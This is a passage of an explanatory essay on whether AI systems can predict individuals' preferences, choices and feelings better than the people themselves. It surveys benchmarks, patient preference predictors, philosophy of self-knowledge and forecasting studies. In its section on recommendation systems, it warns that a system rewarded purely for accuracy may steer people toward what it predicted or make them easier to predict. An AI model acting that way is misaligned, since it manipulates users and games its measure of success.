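More personal information helps only if a model can identify which parts of it matter. An assistant can easily use a message in which the user says they hate crowded restaurants. It is harder to use someone's chat about football to decide how to comfort them after a bad day, even though the chat may reveal something about their personality, which is related to how people cope with distress.

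*VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests such indirect inferences with 3,504 invented people and 12,239 invented conversations. In one task, a model reads a person's past conversations and chooses a suitable way to help them handle an upsetting event. In the other, it decides whether the person's job matches the interests they describe. The table gives each method's average accuracy across six models.

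| Use of the person's history | Coping strategy | Job and interests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 50.0% |
| All of it | 18.4% | 60.8% |
| Passages similar in meaning to the question | 22.7% | 55.7% |
| A summary | 24.2% | 62.2% |
| Fine-tuning on other people's histories and answers | 18.0% | 84.0% |

The models chose coping strategies slightly less accurately when given all the information than when given none. Fine-tuning made their responses resemble the reference answers but did not improve their choice of strategy. Fine-tuned models scored 100% when Jiang and colleagues stated the person's preference outright. Two fine-tuned models scored 57% and 68% when given everything except the link between personality and strategy. Training on worked explanations that included this link raised accuracy on the task by 44 points.

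The low scores are a poorer measure of how well models infer real preferences than the benchmark's name suggests. Nobody asked real people how they wanted to be comforted. The "correct" strategies came from a table of average associations between personality and coping, which Jiang and colleagues describe as weak evidence about any individual. A model could fail because its choice didn't match the table, even though a real user with the same personality might well prefer that choice. The main comparisons also used openly downloadable models, none among the strongest now available. The more durable result is that a longer history doesn't help if the model can't work out what it implies.

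Language models can fail to learn a person's preferences even from directly relevant choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of one respondent's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, then asked them to predict more of that respondent's decisions. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement in the predictions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples was right 82% of the time, or 76% when respondents could also decline to decide. This shows that the examples contained information about the respondent's preferences that the language models didn't use.

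### Patients who cannot be asked

Medicine urgently needs predictions of this kind. When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors in most American states turn to a relative or another surrogate, who is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made. Few patients have left instructions that cover the situation.

Surrogates, who make medical decisions for patients who can't, are not very good at predicting what treatment those patients would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a long coma after a stroke, and surrogates separately guessed their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient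 had chosen did no better than the legal next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

More recent figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) gives a median agreement of 71%, with the middle half of results between 64% and 75%. Evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand helps. The 2007 review found no benefit, and *I Wish I Knew* (2025) notes that these conversations may mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. But a 1994 study in the dementia review linked earlier discussion to markedly better accuracy.

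Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that people want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't. In the scenarios the rule covered, it was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why both figures are well above 68%. As with the life stories, predictions based on what most people want were as accurate as another person's, even a spouse's or child's.

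David Wendler and Annette Rid later proposed a patient preference predictor that would refine the rule with demographic data. Critics replied that a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on what similar people want. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own data, which could include emails, health records, questionnaires and, more controversially, social media posts.

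The best test so far, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025), used simpler methods. It trained conventional models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used the sort of data found in health records, and a third added personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6% accurate. That accuracy is less impressive if most participants gave the same answer. Since the demographic model also beat the partners, much of the advantage may have come from knowing what people in general want.

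*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* found that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of choices between treatments. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% when the model was given five of the patient's earlier choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. A follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, notes that the accuracy of about 70% came from data on patients with similar preferences, which left open whether a model can predict the choices of patients who differ. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. Such agreement is strong evidence only if people choose before they see the system's choice, because they can easily go along with a reasonable suggestion.

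In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer critics of the personalised version. They base their optimism partly on the 85% score from Park and colleagues' first set of twins, but they treat this normalised score as the model's accuracy. The score also came from survey questions close to what the interviews covered, whereas most people's emails contain little about ventilators.

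Some objections concern more than accuracy. Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped build the Swiss models, argued that respecting patients means understanding their reasons, and that a prediction can match a patient's choice by luck. Earp and colleagues reply that if Grandpa doesn't want treatment in a coma, knowing this is useful even without knowing why. They add that a language model could point to its evidence, such as an old email about a friend's father who couldn't speak after a stroke. That would be valuable if the email exists and the surrogate can read it. A general explanation of the patient's values would be much less useful, because language models, like the people in the choice blindness experiments, can give a convincing reason for almost any choice.

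Starke and Jox also worry that a model will default to the most common view in its training data when a patient holds an unusual one. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem that the right fine-tuning could solve. They may be right, but Park and colleagues' interview-based twins still showed the problem, as they were slightly closer to the demographic stereotype than to the person.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that personalised predictors face a dilemma. If a patient's records discuss resuscitation, a relative could read the relevant passage. Otherwise, the model has to infer the answer from other information, which is what current systems do worst. Personalised predictors are most attractive for patients whose records are too long for anyone to search in time, and for those who have nobody to speak for them.

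Surrogates seem open to tools that predict a patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people with experience as surrogates supported using them, though they wanted to keep the final decision. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. The five who wouldn't use one said they had decided according to the patient's best interests, so predicting the patient's choice wouldn't have helped them.

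Matching a relative is also a much lower standard than matching the patient. No test can compare a prediction with what an unconscious patient wants now, and the illness may have changed a patient who recovers. Earp and colleagues therefore recommend testing predictors against healthy people's answers to hypothetical questions and, where possible, against wishes recorded shortly before patients lost capacity.

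### Later satisfaction and regret

For people who can speak for themselves, later feelings partly solve the problem. If someone takes a job and is glad of it a year later, that is some evidence that they wanted it, whether or not the choice was rational.

Comparing a model's forecasts with people's own would be straightforward. Before people moved house, changed jobs or had elective surgery, researchers would ask them how satisfied they expected to be in a year and how likely they were to regret the decision. A model would make the same forecasts from their interviews and records, and the participants would not see them. A year later, the participants would report how satisfied they were and whether they regretted the decision. No such study seems to have been published, so claims that AI can already predict people's regrets better than they can have no direct support.

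The test would also need a baseline, such as the average satisfaction of people who made the same decision. This baseline might be more accurate than people's own forecasts, as another woman's report was in the speed-dating experiment.

Even a correct forecast that someone will be happy with a choice would leave open whether another choice would have been better for them. People experience only the option they choose, so someone who is happy in Leeds might have been happier in Lisbon. People also adapt to what they have, so the same person might have been satisfied in either city but come to want different things in each.

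### Whether there is a preference to find

Psychologists who study constructed preferences argue that people often have no settled preference for an AI to infer until someone asks, and then work one out from whatever cues are available, including the wording of the question.

In work that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found that the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for ordinary goods. If a man would have offered more for a bottle of wine with a different number in mind, it isn't clear which price an AI should try to predict. The order of questions can also change how people describe their values.

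People may revise even their end-of-life wishes when they consider specific cases. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make end-of-life decisions for them over five rounds of medical scenarios, and nine revised at least one of their stated preferences. One participant lowered two ratings, for trade-offs involving pain and cost, from 5 to 1 after the fourth scenario, explaining that resuscitation would be a burden that only prolonged life. Some people changed their settings only to steer the agent, so the count of nine overstates how many changed their minds. The others may have been discovering what they already wanted or forming a view for the first time.

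Random error is easy to confuse with making up a preference on the spot, because both make people inconsistent. In the life-story study, people chose differently about a quarter of the time when they saw the same pair again. Abdel Haq and colleagues' model attributes this to careless answers that hide a stable preference. Many people could equally have had no preference between two decent lives and made one up each time.

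Researchers could distinguish careless errors from preferences that change with the wording by repeatedly asking the same question in different ways. Careless errors should cancel out, leaving the same average answer for every wording. But if a person reliably chooses comfort when the question stresses pain and longer life when it stresses family, more questions will only make the disagreement clearer. A model could learn both patterns and predict each answer correctly, but the person would have no single preference for it to report.

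Most people probably have firm preferences about some things and none about others. Someone may be certain that they don't want to live permanently unconscious, but have no view on how much pain is worth an extra month of life. A good predictor would distinguish the two, for example by giving a probability near one half when the person has no preference, or by showing how its answer changes with the framing of the question. The medical accuracy figures above don't measure this ability, because they count each prediction only as right or wrong.

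An AI that helps people think can also influence the preference it is meant to find. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style have suggested that a tool that predicts patients' preferences could draft someone's advance directive while they are still well, so that they can correct it. This would avoid many of the objections to predicting the wishes of someone who can no longer answer. But a person with no settled view may accept whatever the draft contains, and the prediction will then look accurate because the person adopted it. To find out how often this happens, researchers could give some people a draft based on their own data and others a draft based on a stranger's, then compare how much of the draft each group changes.

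## Whether a correct prediction amounts to knowing the person

Even if a model could forecast someone's choices and feelings more accurately than they could, without influencing them, some philosophers would deny that it knew the person better than the person does. On this view, self-knowledge includes forming opinions and making decisions as well as observing them. The argument is strongest for intentions and current opinions, because what someone sincerely says about these can help to make it true.

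### Predicting and deciding

The philosopher Richard Moran gave the best-known version in a 2001 book, which treats people as active in their own minds rather than as observers of them. Suppose you have promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and the friend asks whether you will really come. You could work out that you have kept seven of your last ten such promises and answer "probably, about 70%". Or you could think about the promise and how much your friend needs the help, and answer "yes, I'll be there". You are predicting your behaviour when you give the percentage, but when you say yes you are deciding what to do, or standing by an earlier decision.

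A stranger with your record could also estimate 70%, and a model with more data could improve on that figure, but neither could say yes on your behalf. If you gave your friend only the percentage, they would have good reason to complain, because you would be treating your own decision as something outside your control.

Moran doesn't think people may ignore their record. Someone who has often let friends down can't simply declare that the past no longer counts. He also accepts that announcing an intention commits a person to an expectation about what will happen, and that this expectation can be wrong. So although deciding and predicting are different acts, what you do on Saturday will show whether your yes was accurate, just as it will show whether the model's prediction was. Many of the voters in Rogers and Aida's study were presumably stating an intention when they said they would vote,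 but their past voting still predicted their turnout better than their answers did.

An example from Jean-Paul Sartre shows why a person can't settle what he will do by consulting his own past behavior. A gambler has resolved to quit, and near the casino he looks to his resolution for reassurance, as if it could hold him back by itself. But it will keep him out only as long as he still stands by it. If he has to work out from his past how strong the resolution is, he is already wavering. An onlooker can treat the resolution as one more fact about the gambler and use it to predict what he will do.

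Other philosophers give prediction a larger role in decisions. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, notes that philosophers usually discuss unhappy cases such as Professor Procrastinate, who has strong reason to write a review but predicts that he won't because he always puts things off. She starts from the happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that people can sometimes use predictions about themselves when deliberating and still treat their choices as their own. This seems right. If a model gives you a 30% chance of oversleeping on Saturday, you can set a second alarm and still be fully responsible for turning up. Using the 30% as an excuse to stay in bed would be different.

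### First-person authority

We normally take people's word about their own minds. If someone sincerely says "I think it's going to rain", that settles what they think, though not whether it will rain. Philosophers call this first-person authority.

Gareth Evans remarked that if someone asks whether you believe there will be a third world war, you think about the state of the world, not about yourself. In answering, you make up your mind. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Self-Knowledge* describes theories on which taking yourself to believe something can itself make it your belief. A model might predict your answer before you have thought about the question, but it would be predicting a view you had not yet formed.

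Accurate information about an attitude doesn't give a person this kind of authority over it. A woman in therapy might conclude from her behavior that she feels betrayed by her sister. But when she asks herself whether her sister did betray her, she sincerely answers no. She knows about the feeling much as her therapist does, and can't yet express it as her own. She would be in the same position if an AI had told her about it, however accurate the AI was.

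First-person authority has limits, though. The encyclopedia gives the example of Kate, who trusts her mother but believes her therapist when he tells her that she doesn't. Kate is wrong about her own attitude because she took his word for it, and a confident AI could mislead people in the same way. Gertler's *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief* (2011) points out that considering a question may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one. Your answer today could therefore be authoritative about what you think now but a poor guide to what you thought yesterday.

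The argument is weaker for desires. You can conclude that soup would be the better lunch and still want chips. Webber (2016) argues that Moran's account can cover desires only if people already have some other way of knowing what they desire. Moran's account hardly applies to traits and habits, since sincerely saying that you are punctual doesn't make you punctual.

### People as their own interpreters

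Gilbert Ryle took nearly the opposite view in 1949. He thought people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, and that their main advantage is always being there to observe. Peter Carruthers developed a modern version in 2011. He proposes that the brain has a single system for reading minds, which evolved for understanding others, and that we also use it to understand ourselves. It interprets whatever the senses and imagination supply, including silent speech.

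Krista Lawlor's example of a woman called Katherine shows how this might work. Katherine is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" go through her head. She wonders whether they express a real longing or an idle thought. She imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she wants another child.

If Katherine has to interpret herself, a model with five years of her messages and the histories of thousands of other parents might draw a sounder conclusion than she does. But only Katherine heard the words and noticed the feeling. Ryle accepted that nobody can overhear another person's silent monologue. The model would therefore depend on what she told it or on other traces of her thoughts.

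Critics object that if self-knowledge rests on empirical grounds, people are only onlookers to their own minds. Sydney Shoemaker argued that a rational person couldn't be generally blind to their own beliefs, and Richard Moran argued that people who can only interpret their attitudes are alienated from them. *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* (2018) defends the empirical view against this objection.

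The psychological evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments fit Ryle's view, while Morris and colleagues' rental-home experiments count against it. Wilson later wrote that the 1977 argument was wrong about responses that the conscious self causes. The evidence best fits a pluralist view, on which people know different states of mind in different ways. On that view, a machine could interpret Katherine's half-formed wish better than she can and still have to rely on her report of what she has just decided.

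Present sensations are a special case. As the philosopher Alvin Goldman noted, a brain scan can identify pain only because researchers have already matched scans with people's reports of pain. The evidence that a machine reads sensations correctly therefore comes from those reports, so it would be hard to show that the machine was generally more accurate than they are.

### What Fisher says algorithms leave out

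In *Algorithms and Subjectivity* (2022), the sociologist Eran Fisher objects that algorithms produce knowledge about people without involving the self, which used to take part in creating such knowledge. He told Oshan Jarow in an interview that looking at yourself changes you, whereas looking at a stone doesn't change the stone.

*AI as epistemic media and the future of subjectivity* (2024) mainly compares recommendation systems with diaries. A diarist records events in order and may notice a pattern when rereading the entries later. A recommendation system also records events in order, but it finds the patterns automatically, and the person never rereads the record. Someone who notices that they have spent every evening watching cat videos might decide to do something else, whereas the system is more likely to recommend another cat video.

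Fisher also compares algorithms with therapists, who may see a problem long before the patient does but try to help the patient see it for themselves, because doing so is part of the change. He thinks people can't argue with an algorithm's conclusions. A woman reading a magazine in the 1950s could see that she was expected to care about cosmetics and her husband's dinner, and she could reject this. A platform might put a woman today in a category called something like N3764, which gives her nothing to reject.

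This criticism fits recommendation systems, which Fisher mostly studied, better than chatbots. Someone can ask a chatbot why it predicted that they are unhappy at work, correct it, and change their own mind during the conversation. That is closer to writing in a diary or talking to a therapist. However, the reasons a chatbot gives may not be what produced its prediction, so the person may be arguing with an explanation made up afterwards.

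Razinsky (2023), in *Better than they know themselves?*, goes further than Fisher and argues that algorithms can't know people better than they know themselves, even though people know themselves badly. Harari has said that he realised he was gay at 21, and that a computer tracking his eyes might have worked it out when he was 14. Razinsky argues that the computer's classification and Harari's realisation are different kinds of knowledge, because coming to understand himself as gay was part of what being gay meant for Harari. People's blind spots are part of them too. If your friends know you have a temper and you deny it, a description that leaves out the denial misses something about you.

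The best reply is that most claims about AI are narrower than this. A doctor can know that you have diabetes before you know it, without knowing what the illness will mean in your life. A computer that correctly predicted, when Harari was 14, how he would later describe himself would also have been right about something he didn't yet know. A model can also predict denial, for example that you will lose your temper on Friday and insist on Saturday that you were calm. Razinsky accepts that algorithms can outperform people's self-knowledge in some respects and, disagreeing with Fisher, even says that the fully rational, self-directed person was always a myth.

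Fisher's argument still holds against this reply if we read it as a claim about what people lose when they stop examining themselves. That loss could be serious even if every prediction were correct, so it is a reason to be careful about how people use accurate predictions.

### Telling people what they will do

A prediction is self-fulfilling if announcing it makes the outcome more likely, and self-defeating if announcing it makes the outcome less likely. Someone told they will hate a party may arrive in a bad mood and hate it. Someone told they will skip the gym may go just to prove the prediction wrong.

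An announced prediction can still be correct if it allows for its own effect. Let p be the probability that the forecaster announces, and f(p) the real probability once the person has heard it. The forecast is correct when

f(p) = p

Suppose Tom has a 70% chance of going to the gym on Monday if nobody says anything, but dislikes being predictable. If an app tells him his chance of going is p, his actual chance becomes 0.9 − 0.6p. Announcing 70% lowers his chance to 48%, which makes the forecast wrong, while announcing 56% makes his chance about 56%. An accurate forecast is therefore 56% if Tom hears it and 70% if he doesn't. Herbert Simon made a similar argument about published election forecasts in 1954. As long as people's response changes smoothly with the announced number, at least one announcement will be correct.

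Tom's chance of going may not change smoothly with the number the app announces. For example, if he always does the opposite of whatever the app calls more likely, no announcement can be right, even if the app could predict him perfectly when it kept its prediction secret. If he is instead so suggestible that his chance of going always equals the announced number, every announcement is right, and we can't learn from its accuracy what he would have done without hearing it.

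### The box experiments

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether people change their choices merely because they believe an AI has predicted them. Their four studies, with 1,305 participants, used a version of Newcomb's paradox in which participants could take Box B alone or both Box A and Box B. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. Participants didn't know the prediction, and the contents were fixed before they chose.

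Taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking Box B alone, whatever Box B contains. But someone who trusts the predictor might reason that people who take only Box B tend to find $3 in it. With these amounts, that reasoning favours taking only Box B if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time.

The AI made no real predictions, and participants heard nothing about its accuracy. The table compares how many of them gave up the guaranteed dollar with how many did so among people who were told that a random device had filled Box B.

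| Study | Random device | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First study, 200 people | 26% | 41% |
| Second study, no interaction beforehand | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| Second study, with interaction beforehand | 15.3% | 42.0% |

Across both studies, the AI label multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70. (Odds are the number of people who gave it up divided by the number who didn't, so this doesn't mean 3.39 times as many people gave it up.) In the interactive version, a chatbot asked about the person's purchases and attitude to risk, then claimed to know what they would do, but this made no detectable difference.

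The effect is large, but confidence in the AI's accuracy explains only part of it. Participants in the second study thought the AI would be right about 62% or 63% of the time, slightly below the two-thirds that would justify giving up the dollar. Those who took one box rated its accuracy about the same as those who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in whether they treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted.

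Some participants wrote that they took only Box B because they expected the AI to predict they would play safe, and they wanted to do the opposite. This is a mistake, since Box B would be empty if the AI had predicted that. But it means that some people made this choice to go along with the supposed prediction, while others made it to defy the prediction.

In the third study, 303 people considered everyday versions of the problem. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they will interview elsewhere, and they must decide whether to accept another interview. Across three such stories, people gave up the extra benefit more often when an AI (26.7%) or a human expert (36.6%) had made a prediction than when nobody had (10.6%), so the effect is not specific to AI.

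In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and both boxes for the rest. Its predictions used no information about the players, yet their overall accuracy rose from 50.7% at the start to 59.2% by the end. Naito and Shirado describe this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. Much of the rise also has a simpler explanation. It came from the group for whom the AI always predicted both boxes. Box B was empty for them in every round, so they had good reason to start taking the dollar.

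### Accuracy when the system also recommends

The fourth study shows on a small scale how accuracy can rise without better prediction. Recommendation systems have far more opportunity to raise accuracy this way, because they choose what people see. Suppose a streaming service predicts that a group of users will watch a film, and puts it at the top of their screens. If 40% of them watch it, but only 10% would have watched it otherwise, then three-quarters of the service's correct predictions came true because of where it placed the film.

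Fisher told Jarow that 80% of the films people watch on Netflix result from its recommendations. That figure doesn't measure how well Netflix knows its users, because it doesn't separate their tastes from the effect of seeing the recommendations. Netflix could separate the two by recording its predictions for everyone, hiding the recommendations from a random group, and scoring the predictions for that group alone. The difference in accuracy between that group and everyone else would measure the recommendations' influence.

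A correct prediction is weak evidence of insight if the system may have persuaded the person to do what it predicted. A chatbot might, for example, predict that someone will leave their partner and then spend a month discussing the relationship with them. Rewarding such a system purely for accuracy also rewards it for steering people towards what it predicted, or for making them easier to predict. Keeping the forecast hidden doesn't remove the system's earlier influence. Razinsky notes that predictive systems help to form the desires they predict. If a user's taste in music comes from ten years of a service's recommendations, that taste will be fairly easy for the same service to predict.

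### Which claims survive

Suppose a model gives Anna a 90% chance of leaving her job this year, while she says she intends to stay. None of the philosophical arguments shows that her forecast must be better, and a direct comparison on enough employees could show that the model predicts resignations better than they do. The same is true of habits, later feelings and traits, though testing predictions of traits requires evidence other than the person's own questionnaire answers.

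The claim that Anna doesn't really intend to stay would be much harder to justify. She might be deceiving herself, but her sincere statement carries special authority about her own intention, and resigning in October wouldn't show that she was wrong about it in March. Her wants are an intermediate case, because she could misread them, as Katherine could, or have no settled preference until someone asks. If the question is whether she should stay, a forecast can inform her decision, but she still has to make it.

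So Moran and Fisher give good reasons to reject the idea that a sufficiently accurate machine could take over the work of knowing oneself. They do much less to answer Harari's warning about manipulation. A recruiter who wants Anna to resign could do a great deal with a reliable prediction of which message she will answer, without understanding her as she understands herself.

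## Forecasts, general AI timelines and the signs to watch

Predictions that AI will know people better than they know themselves rarely give a specific date. The year 2029, which is easy to associate with this idea, comes from a different forecast.

### Forecasts without dates

In 2014 the Observer interviewed Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who was then Google's director of engineering. HuffPost quotes the Observer as saying that, through his project, Google would have read every email and document a user had ever written and would know them better than their partner does, "Better, perhaps, than even yourself". The only indication of timing is HuffPost's word "soon". Kurzweil himself described a narrower goal, which was for computers to read everything on the web and discuss it well enough to answer people's questions.

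He predicted that computers would become cleverer than people in 2029. The Japan Times reports that he also expected them to pass the Turing test that year, which he took to mean behaving as intelligently as a human. A computer could pass by talking to a stranger without being able to predict anything the stranger will do. Harari's warnings have no date, and because they require only that algorithms do better than the average person, he could argue that some of them have already come true.

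AI company leaders talk more about products than about prediction. In May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described an ideal model that could draw on a record of your whole life. Two months later Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote that a personal superintelligence that "knows us deeply" would be the most useful kind. The products have started to arrive. The Economist's *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* (2026) covers Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and a start-up called Instinct, and suggests that the era of personal AI agents may have begun. Knowing that you want a table for two at eight, as an assistant must, is much easier than predicting whether you will enjoy the evening. But assistants that handle people's messages and bookings could collect the records needed for better predictions.

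The most precise forecast is in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026), which predicts that AI systems trained on long observation of a person will approach that person's accuracy at predicting their own decisions. It sets a threshold:

required accuracy = (1 − δ) × people's accuracy at self-prediction

Here δ is how much that accuracy varies from person to person, relative to the average. In the paper's invented example, people predict their scheduling decisions for the next day with 75% accuracy and δ is 8%, so the AI needs 0.92 × 75%, or 69%. This threshold is generous because the AI can meet it while being less accurate than the person, and it gets easier to meet as people differ more in self-knowledge. The paper gives no year for when AI will meet it.

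No well-known survey or prediction market seems to cover when AI will match self-knowledge. The nearest substitutes are forecasts about AI in general, which are only indirect evidence.

### What the sceptics argue

David Gal, a marketing professor, argued in Fortune in 2021 that many of the preferences AI is supposed to predict don't exist yet. Hardly anyone has a favourite toaster before shopping for one. People form a preference while comparing toasters, often because of a review they have just read, and nobody could have predicted which review that would be. Gal accepts that some choices, such as a daily latte, are easy to predict, but he thinks predicting them takes little data or sophistication. He also cites two reviews of research on recommendation systems, which concluded that much of the claimed progress was illusory because simple methods did about as well as complex ones.

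If Gal is right, the shopper can't predict which toaster she will buy either. His argument is a reason to expect poor predictions from everyone, but it doesn't show that AI will do worse than the person. It also predates the language models that now make most of these predictions.

Peng and colleagues expect readers to object that digital twins will improve as language models do. They answer that the personal records may contain too little information for any model to predict well. They suggest treating twins as well-informed advisers instead of copies.

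The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, argue that chance makes some errors unavoidable in forecasting human affairs, and that skilled people are already close to the limit of accuracy. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. But most people have no training in forecasting their own lives, and they make large, consistent errors when they try. An AI could correct many of those errors even if the limit is low.

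### People against recommenders

*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, November 2026) compared people's and machines' predictions of the same later experience. The data came from MovieLens, a website where members rate films and receive recommendations. For about a year from March 2023, MovieLens asked members on its homepage how they expected to rate films they said they hadn't seen. Members ignored 98.8% of these requests but made 26,020 forecasts. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day after making the forecast.

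Chen and colleagues compared the members' forecasts with those of the site's own recommender and other recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings. The table shows how closely each forecast tracked the later ratings, and how often it put two films rated by the same member in the right order.

| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens's recommender | 0.34 | 56% |
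| Trained recommenders | 0.54–0.59 | 64–67% |
| The member | 0.69 | 72% |

Members' forecasts were off by 0.61 stars on average, while every machine's forecasts were off by at least 0.72. Members also clearly beat the trained recommenders on correlation, though their lead in ordering films could be due to chance.

To explain the result, Chen and colleagues divide a rating into four parts:

rating = film's general appeal + member's generosity + personal match + noise

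A recommender can estimate a popular film's appeal from thousands of ratings, and how generously a member rates from their past ratings. It has less information about how well this film suits this person. The member may love the director's earlier work without having rated it, or may have disliked the trailer. After the researchers removed the effect of the member's and the film's average ratings, the members' forecasts still had a correlation of 0.63 with the remaining variation in ratings, compared with at most 0.47 for the machines. On old films with many ratings, the machines did at least as well as the members.

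The results count against a strong version of Gal's argument, since people evidently had fairly specific preferences about films before watching them. They also contradict the claim in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* that recommendation systems are already close to human self-prediction. The paper allows a shortfall of 8%, so a recommender would need a correlation of about 0.63 to count as close to the members' 0.69, and none reached it.

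Only 2% of the forecasts led to a usable rating, and people mostly watch films they expect to like. The members' lead remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Members might also have rated films to match their predictions. To check, Chen and colleagues looked at films that members had rated years earlier but later said they had not seen. The new forecasts could not have influenced these old ratings, and the correlation between the two was 0.67, although some members may have half remembered the films.

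The study's largest limitation is that it tested recommenders built mainly from ratings. A language model with access to someone's messages might have found a message complaining about the trailer. The test therefore shows that people know things ratings don't contain, and a model with more personal data might close some of the gap.

### Newer models, same people

The best evidence on the rate of progress comes from Park and colleagues, who built twins of the same 1,052 people with GPT-4o and then with Claude Opus 5.5, a model roughly two years newer. The correlations in the table are across people, so they measure how well the twins captured differences between individuals.

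| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 | People's retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSS accuracy, demographics only | 56.2% | 60.4% | 79.5% |
| GSS accuracy, interview and survey | 68.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Points added by interview and survey | 12.1 | 12.4 | – |
| GSS correlation, interview, corrected for noise | 0.65 | 0.66 | – |
| Big Five correlation, interview | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Economic games correlation, interview | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
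| Size of experimental effects, interview, relative to people's | 3.3 | 5.2 | 1 |

The GSS correlations are for questions with ordered options.

The twins with an interview and survey gained 4.5 points in two years and are 6.7 points short of matching people's consistency. At that rate, they would match it in about three more years.

That extrapolation is probably wrong, because the twins given only demographic facts improved almost as much. Some of the improvement also seems to have come from more consistent answers. The GPT-4o twins repeated only 79% of their answers when asked twice, and the two models' correlations are almost the same after correction for noise.

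The Big Five result is more encouraging because the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.56, although steadier answers may also explain part of this increase. In the economic games, both models were close to useless for telling people apart. The newer model also exaggerated the effects of experiments more than the older one, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more realistic.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The GPT-4o twins also reasoned step by step before answering and received notes the model had written from the perspective of a psychologist, an economist and other experts. Park and colleagues dropped both for Opus 5.5 because neither improved its results.

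The rise in headline normalised accuracy from 85% in 2024 to 92% in 2026 is a poor measure of progress, because the questions changed and the 2024 figure was for twins built from interviews alone. On the current questions, the accuracy of interview-based twins rose from 83% with GPT-4o to 88% with Opus 5.5.

Across Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, none of the newer general-purpose models was significantly better than GPT-4.1, and Centaur was worse. But the newer models all came out within a year of GPT-4.1, and none is from 2026, so this is weaker evidence of a plateau than it may seem.

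In 2026 AI improved far faster on reasoning tests such as ARC-AGI-3, which sets unfamiliar puzzles, than at predicting people. One likely reason is that a puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so a better reasoner gets further with the same information. A person's record may not contain enough to show whether they trust banks. This would also explain why extra reasoning didn't help Opus 5.5 predict people's answers, even when it produced about twelve times as much text.

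### What general AI timelines add

Forecasts of general AI vary widely and go out of date quickly. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The researchers answered well before the advances of 2026, so their estimates would probably be earlier now. Kurzweil predicted a much earlier date, 2029, which he described in 2014 as close to the median among experts.

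Progress in forecasting world events is more relevant, because it also involves predicting people. The forecasting website Metaculus compares AI systems with human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten extrapolated that the best systems would have scored about 31 in July 2026, compared with 36 for top professionals. The systems were improving by 0.9 points a month, and at that rate they would close the gap in about six months. Humans took the top two places in a recent Metaculus tournament, and an AI came third. Metaculus users gave a 95% chance that an AI would win one of these tournaments before 2030.

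Astral Codex Ten treats this as a test of Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction and expects a decisive answer within about two years. If AI forecasters level off near the best humans, that will support the idea that chance limits how accurate forecasts can be, but if they keep improving, skilled people were further from the limit than the sceptics thought.

Neither result would settle how well AI can predict individuals. An election forecaster has polls, past results and thousands of published analyses, while someone predicting whether Anna will leave her job may have little more than Anna's account of it.

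### Sooner or later than general AI

AI could rival self-knowledge well before it can do most human work. Predicting people does not require robotics or the ability to carry out long projects alone, and messages, purchases and phone records already contain a great deal of useful data. In some areas, people also predict their own behavior poorly. For example, past voting records already predict turnout better than voters do, without any advanced AI.

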